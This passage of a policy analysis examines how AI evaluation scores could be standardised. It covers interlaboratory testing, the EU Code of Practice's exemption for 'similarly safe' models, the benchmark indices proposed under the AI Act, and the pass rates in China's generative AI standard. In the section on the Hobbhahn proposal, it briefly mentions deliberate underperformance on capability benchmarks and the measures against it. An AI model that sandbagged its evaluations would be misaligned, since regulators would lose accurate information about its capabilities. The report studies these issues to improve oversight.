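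A z between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one above 3 or below −3 requires action. If the organiser of the Network's mathematics test had set a reference value of 95% and an accepted standard deviation of 1.5 points, the first results would have given the US a z of 0.9, the UK −0.1 and Singapore −3.4. Singapore would have had to look for an error, even without seeing the other institutes' logs.

*Accreditation* means that an independent body examines a laboratory, certifies its competence and re-examines it periodically. The usual standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires suitable methods, trained staff, estimates of uncertainty and regular checks, including comparisons with other laboratories. Many accrediting bodies recognise one another's decisions, which helps countries accept foreign test reports without repeating the tests.

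AI testers have taken some of these steps. They can already use open models as common samples, as the Network's members do, but they have no agreed reference score for such a model under a fixed setup. The pilot and the test by Singapore and South Korea resembled interlaboratory tests, but had only three and two participants respectively. Shared software such as Inspect removes some differences in procedure, although a bug in it would affect every laboratory that uses it.

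Institutes could produce a simple reference material for grading software at little cost. For example, if a file contained a model's answers to 200 questions and experts agreed that 140 were correct, every laboratory's grading software should report exactly 70%. Such a file would have exposed Singapore's problem with extracting answers, but not the token limit, because grading the file doesn't involve running a model. To check the token limit, a laboratory would have to run an open model and compare its score with a reference value.

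Accreditation would be harder because an assessor needs requirements to check, such as "keep complete logs" or "use the same grading for every model". An instruction to "choose an appropriate number of attempts" leaves the assessor to judge whether one attempt is enough.

### The case against standardising too early

A standard can make a poor test hard to replace. Formal standards often take years to agree, longer than most new benchmarks stay useful. If a regulator had made SWE-bench Verified the official test of programming ability in 2025, then followed OpenAI's advice to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, it would already need a third test.

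Prescribed settings can also become outdated. A standard for hacking tests that set token budgets at levels typical before 2026 would now underestimate the newest models the most.

A fixed test also gives developers a target. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft applies Goodhart's law to AI, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could limit innovation or encourage developers to game the system.

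Another risk is that regulators will prefer the tests that are easiest to standardise. The Network points out that automatic grading draws testers towards abilities that a machine can score easily. NIST and the Network both began with automated tests, for good practical reasons. If only these tests have an agreed procedure, lawmakers may refer to them even where a study with human participants would be more relevant.

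Delaying standardisation also has drawbacks. A NIST (2026) report on the effects of AI standards lists testing methods among the areas where people see an urgent need for standards. Without a standard, developers' own practices become the norm, and developers remain free to choose the number of trials or leave out some of the tasks.

These objections apply mainly to standards that fix particular questions and settings. Rules about logs, version numbers and joint tests go out of date more slowly because they do not depend on which benchmark is current. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, applies both to laboratories that measure lead in water and to those that test the strength of steel, and laboratories can adopt better methods without a new edition of the standard. But accreditation alone would not make two scores comparable. Chemists also need a prescribed method for each substance, and somebody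 would similarly have to fix the prompt, scaffold and budget for each AI test and decide when to change them.

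## Rules that already rely on evaluation scores

Governments have written AI evaluations into their rules even though there is no agreed way to measure. Few of these rules need measurements as precise as a minimum capital ratio does. Some only require an organisation to run tests, while others also require it to report the results, compare models or reach a minimum score.

| Demand | Example | Who picks the test |
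|---|---|---|
| Run tests | A US federal agency tests high-impact AI before using it | The agency |
| Report results | A developer sends the EU's AI Office its results and settings | The developer |
| Compare models | A developer checks that a new model scores no higher than one it already considers safe | The developer |
| Meet a number | At least 90% of a Chinese AI service's sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks | Mostly the provider, within rules on size and coverage |

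### Tests without a pass mark

The US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for the AI that federal agencies use. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes what the office's April 2025 memo requires for "high-impact" AI. The agency must test the system under realistic conditions before using it and assess its benefits and risks. An independent reviewer within the agency then checks the assessment, and the agency monitors the system once it is in use. The duties it describes include no benchmark or pass mark, so two agencies could test the same model on different cases, reach opposite verdicts and both comply.

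Ho and colleagues worry more about overreliance on benchmarks, which don't measure how people use a system in practice. They recommend pilots, randomised trials and continuing measurement. A benefits office can use a trial to decide whether to keep a tool. But the result also depends on the office's staff, cases and procedures, so it is a poor basis for comparing models.

An evaluator also needs permission to test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence for a new AI product would have prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. In a federal contract for high-stakes AI, such a clause would conflict with OMB's procurement rules.

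Reporting duties can be just as open-ended. In 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of certain high-risk models share the results of red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. Seven leading companies had already promised to do red-teaming, but their commitments did not define it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

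### What "reproducible" means in the European Code

A Code of Practice details the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission says the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is relevant only to the few developers whose models the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance with the Act but is not conclusive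 proof of it.

Appendix 3 requires a full evaluation to have three qualities. *Internal validity* means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A developer can support this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts and measures to keep test items out of the training data. *External validity* means that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. *Reproducibility* is the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions.

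The Code's definition of reproducibility does not specify how close results must be to count as "consistent", and it covers only tests run under the same conditions. When Singapore and the US first tested Llama on mathematics, their scores differed by 6.5 points, partly because they had set different token limits. That gap would not count as a failure to reproduce under the definition, because the conditions differed. A developer can point to a successful rerun by a third party as evidence, but it can also give the AI Office its data, code and documentation, or use public tools. Providing the code makes a rerun possible but does not show whether the results would agree.

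Other parts of Appendix 3 make scores from different developers harder to compare. Developers must use elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do and how the model is expected to be used in their products. A company that sells a programming agent would test its model with an agent's scaffold and tools, while one that sells a plain chatbot might use much less. Both would follow the Code, but to rank the two models, a regulator would have to ask for a second test with a common setup.

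### What the AI Office receives

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code sends the AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The report explains how the developer ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance. The Code does not call for a comparison with other developers' models.

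The developer also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a judge model misgrades 5% of the answers, five samples have only a 23% chance of including an error (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 95% for 60 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would usually need them to detect errors at that rate.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and cannot find any. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, developers commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These commitments give outsiders a much better chance to check a developer's scores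 than the voluntary arrangements evaluators have mostly relied on. However, a developer can avoid both forms of outside testing if it shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The Code requires signatories to divide each of the four named risks into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current ability. Signatories describe the protections each tier would require. They may release the model only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they choose the tiers and the tests themselves.

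Suppose developer A's critical tier for cyberattacks begins when a model solves half of a set of short hacking tasks, and developer B's begins when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Both tiers are measurable, but a model could cross A's threshold and still be far below B's, because long attacks require an agent to keep track of its work over many steps. If both companies report that their models have not reached the critical tier, the AI Office cannot conclude that the models are equally safe. It can check whether each company has followed its own rules and whether those rules are reasonable.

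The tiers may also include estimates of risk, which a developer can express as a word like "moderate" or "critical". This lets developers use judgement where no test settles the question, as OpenAI did when it decided to treat GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology. But two companies' "High" categories may start at different levels of danger.

The Code requires developers to add a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin must account for weak elicitation, abilities that improve after the test, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. For example, if outside teams have typically got hacking scores ten points higher than the developer did, the developer would need the protections for a tier that begins at 50% once its own score reached 40%. A developer can calculate such a margin only if outsiders have retested its earlier models, which is another reason outside access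 is valuable.

### Which models count as the most advanced

The duties on systemic risk apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying this definition requires some way to rank models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, with the text as of 27 July 2026, provides for assessment by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not name a benchmark or set a score.

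The article sets one numerical threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The amount of computation is only an indirect sign of ability, but it does not depend on prompts, scaffolds or graders. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and benchmark results are among the criteria it considers. It can adopt legal acts to adjust the threshold or add benchmarks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the law, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

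Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how this might be done. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Commission's research service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They propose to combine several benchmarks into one weighted score and compare it with that of a reference model. In its simplest form, such a score is

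index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where s₁ to sₘ are the model's scores on m benchmarks and w₁ to wₘ are their weights. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums along which models differ most. In an earlier study that Hobbhahn and colleagues cite, three such sums accounted for 97% of the variation in models' benchmark results.

An index is less sensitive to chance than a single score. If four independent benchmarks with equal weights each have a standard error of 2.8 points, the standard error of their average is 1.4. But if a laboratory's setup lowers every score by three points, the average is also three points too low. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore say the authority should publish a detailed procedure if developers are to assess their own models.

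How precise the scores need to be under the law depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o in their example but leave the choice to the authority. Today's leading models would be easy to classify against an old model like GPT-4o, since nearly all of them score well above it. If the reference were the best current model, as the Act's definition might suggest, a difference of one or two points could determine whether a close rival has extra duties.

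To save work, the proposal would let a developer skip the remaining tests if its model does poorly on a single benchmark. A fault in that benchmark, such as a problem with the answer format, could then exempt a capable model, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for such faults. Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against deliberate underperformance.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' suggested list of benchmarks includes GPQA-Diamond and a subset of SWE-bench Verified, which have both already lost much of their value. They expected the list to become outdated and recommended updating the benchmarks, thresholds and procedure every six months. They also suggested private benchmarks. Frequent updates would keep the index useful, but the authority would have to link old scores to new ones each time.

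*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, from the same collection, proposes adding safety benchmarks as a second trigger alongside capability. It acknowledges that these benchmarks are still in development. Since testers can disagree about what a model should refuse, a safety trigger would probably be harder to apply consistently than a capability trigger.

### Testing a "negligible" margin

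The Code's rule on similarly safe models is the European provision that depends most directly on small differences between scores. Under this rule, a developer compares a new model with a safe reference model. The reference must have gone through a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it will often be one of the developer's own models.

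To qualify for the exemption, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Benchmark scores alone are not enough, because the developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

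The Code does not define "negligible". Suppose both models attempt the same 200 tasks. The reference model solves 120 and the new model solves 128, a lead of four percentage points. The new model solves 24 tasks that the reference model fails, and fails 16 that the reference model solves. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the 95% margin of error is 6.2 points and the lead is not statistically significant.

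The test could rule out neither equality nor a lead of nine points, so it does not show that the models are equal. If developers could treat scores within the margin of error as equal, they would benefit from using poorer tests. With only 50 tasks and the same rate of disagreement between the models, the margin would be about 12 points, and an even larger lead would count as equal.

Medical researchers have a better method for showing that one treatment is not appreciably worse than another, called a non-inferiority test. Applied here, the regulator first chooses the largest increase it would tolerate, δ. The new model passes only if

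observed difference + 1.645 × standard error ≤ δ

With the factor 1.645, a model whose true lead is δ has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the example, the left-hand side is 9.2 points, so the model would fail unless the regulator tolerated an increase that large. This method fits the Code's instruction to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" better than testing for a significant difference does.

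The table shows how large a test must be to give the new model an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equally good. The second column assumes one run per model and that the models' results differ on 20% of the tasks, as in the example. The third assumes a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, the median in the experiment on SWE-bench Verified.

| Tolerated increase, δ | Tasks needed for a claim about similar tasks in general | Runs per model for a claim about one fixed benchmark |
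|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 500 | 2 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 7 |
| 1 point | 12,400 | 28 |

A developer can afford to run a lightweight benchmark seven times, so a margin of two points is realistic for a fixed set of tasks. It is much less realistic for a claim about hacking or biology in general, because most benchmarks have far too few tasks to support one that precisely.

The word "all" makes the rule stricter. If a developer uses five independent benchmarks and allows no margin, an equally good model has only about a 1 in 32 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all five. A margin that gives it an 80% chance of passing each benchmark raises its chance of passing all five to about one in three. A developer could improve those odds by using fewer benchmarks, so the regulator would have to fix the list as well as the margin. It would also have to exclude benchmarks on which both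 models score close to 100%, because these cannot reveal an increase.

The comparison also gives a developer a reason to seek a high score for the reference model, whereas developers normally gain from low scores on dangerous abilities. The developer could spend weeks tuning prompts for the reference model and only a day on the new one. Running both with the same scaffold and budget would only partly solve this, since newer models often make better use of a large budget. The AI Office could ask for both models' scores at several budgets and reject the claim if the new model scores higher at any of them.

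The Code seems to prevent a developer from raising the ceiling step by step by comparing each model with the one before. Five models in a row, each two points better than the last, would raise it by ten points. A reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified as similarly safe may have skipped parts of it, so it may not be eligible as a reference.

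The Code also exempts a developer from the chapter's commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the Code does not specify a test or margin for this comparison, or how to treat a model that is worse at mathematics but better at hacking than the downloadable one.

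### China's minimum pass rate

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 for generative AI services, is closer to a minimum capital ratio than any of the American and European provisions above. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion. Its translators at Georgetown University consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

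The 90% minimum is in the main text. An appendix "for reference" adds two limits on refusals and the sizes of the tests.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a listed risk | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90% in each |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
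| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal tests work well together, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The samples are also large enough to keep sampling error fairly small. With 1,000 independent questions and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is just under one percentage point.

The larger uncertainty comes from the questions, which the standard does not supply. It specifies how many questions the bank must contain, which risks, languages and media they must cover, and that the bank must change at least once a month. Its requirements are addressed to service providers, which should repeat "in-house safety assessments" after important updates, so a provider would normally build its own question bank. Authorities and outside evaluators may use the same methods, and could get a different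 result with their own questions.

The minimum numbers of questions for individual risks leave a provider much freedom. Seventeen risks must have at least 50 questions each and the other 14 at least 20 each, for a total of 1,130. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 questions as it likes. A model that gives acceptable answers to 85% of the 1,130 questions that make up the minimum and 99% of 870 easier ones has an overall rate of 91% and passes. This makes the overall rate hard to interpret, as a bank's capital ratio would be if the bank could choose some of the loans that count.

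The average can also hide a complete failure on particular risks. On a test of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks and still reach 90% if it answered everything else acceptably. The standard does not set a separate minimum for each risk. A regulator worried about one kind of harm would learn more from the 31 separate rates than from the total.

A provider may also train its model on questions like those in the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, then retesting it. Its instructions for the final assessment do not require a separate bank, so a high pass rate may partly reflect that training.

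Graders add further uncertainty. The standard requires human graders and software such as keyword filters to each find at least 90% of a model's answers acceptable. Using both is a useful safeguard because a keyword filter can miss harmful content expressed in harmless words. For training data, the minimum is 96% for human checks and 98% for software. The standard does not explain the difference, but a stricter limit for software would make sense if it tends to miss more problems.

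Another country could not adopt the score without adopting China's definition of a risk. China's list of risks includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property, which other governments might also want to test, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The questions a model should answer must cover, among other subjects, China's political system, culture and heroic martyrs. The list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, two of the risks that the European Code requires developers to examine. The AI Office would therefore learn almost nothing from a 95% pass in China about whether a model had reached a European developer's critical tier.

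The Chinese standard sets a fixed minimum and a common list of risks, so a regulator can at least identify what else it needs to compare providers. The authority could compare two pass rates much more directly if it drew up one secret bank of questions, ran every service on it and used the same graders. The European Code would need more decisions first, since each developer chooses both the test and the threshold. However, the Code also requires developers to keep and share detailed records, which would make it easier to find out why two developers' results differ.
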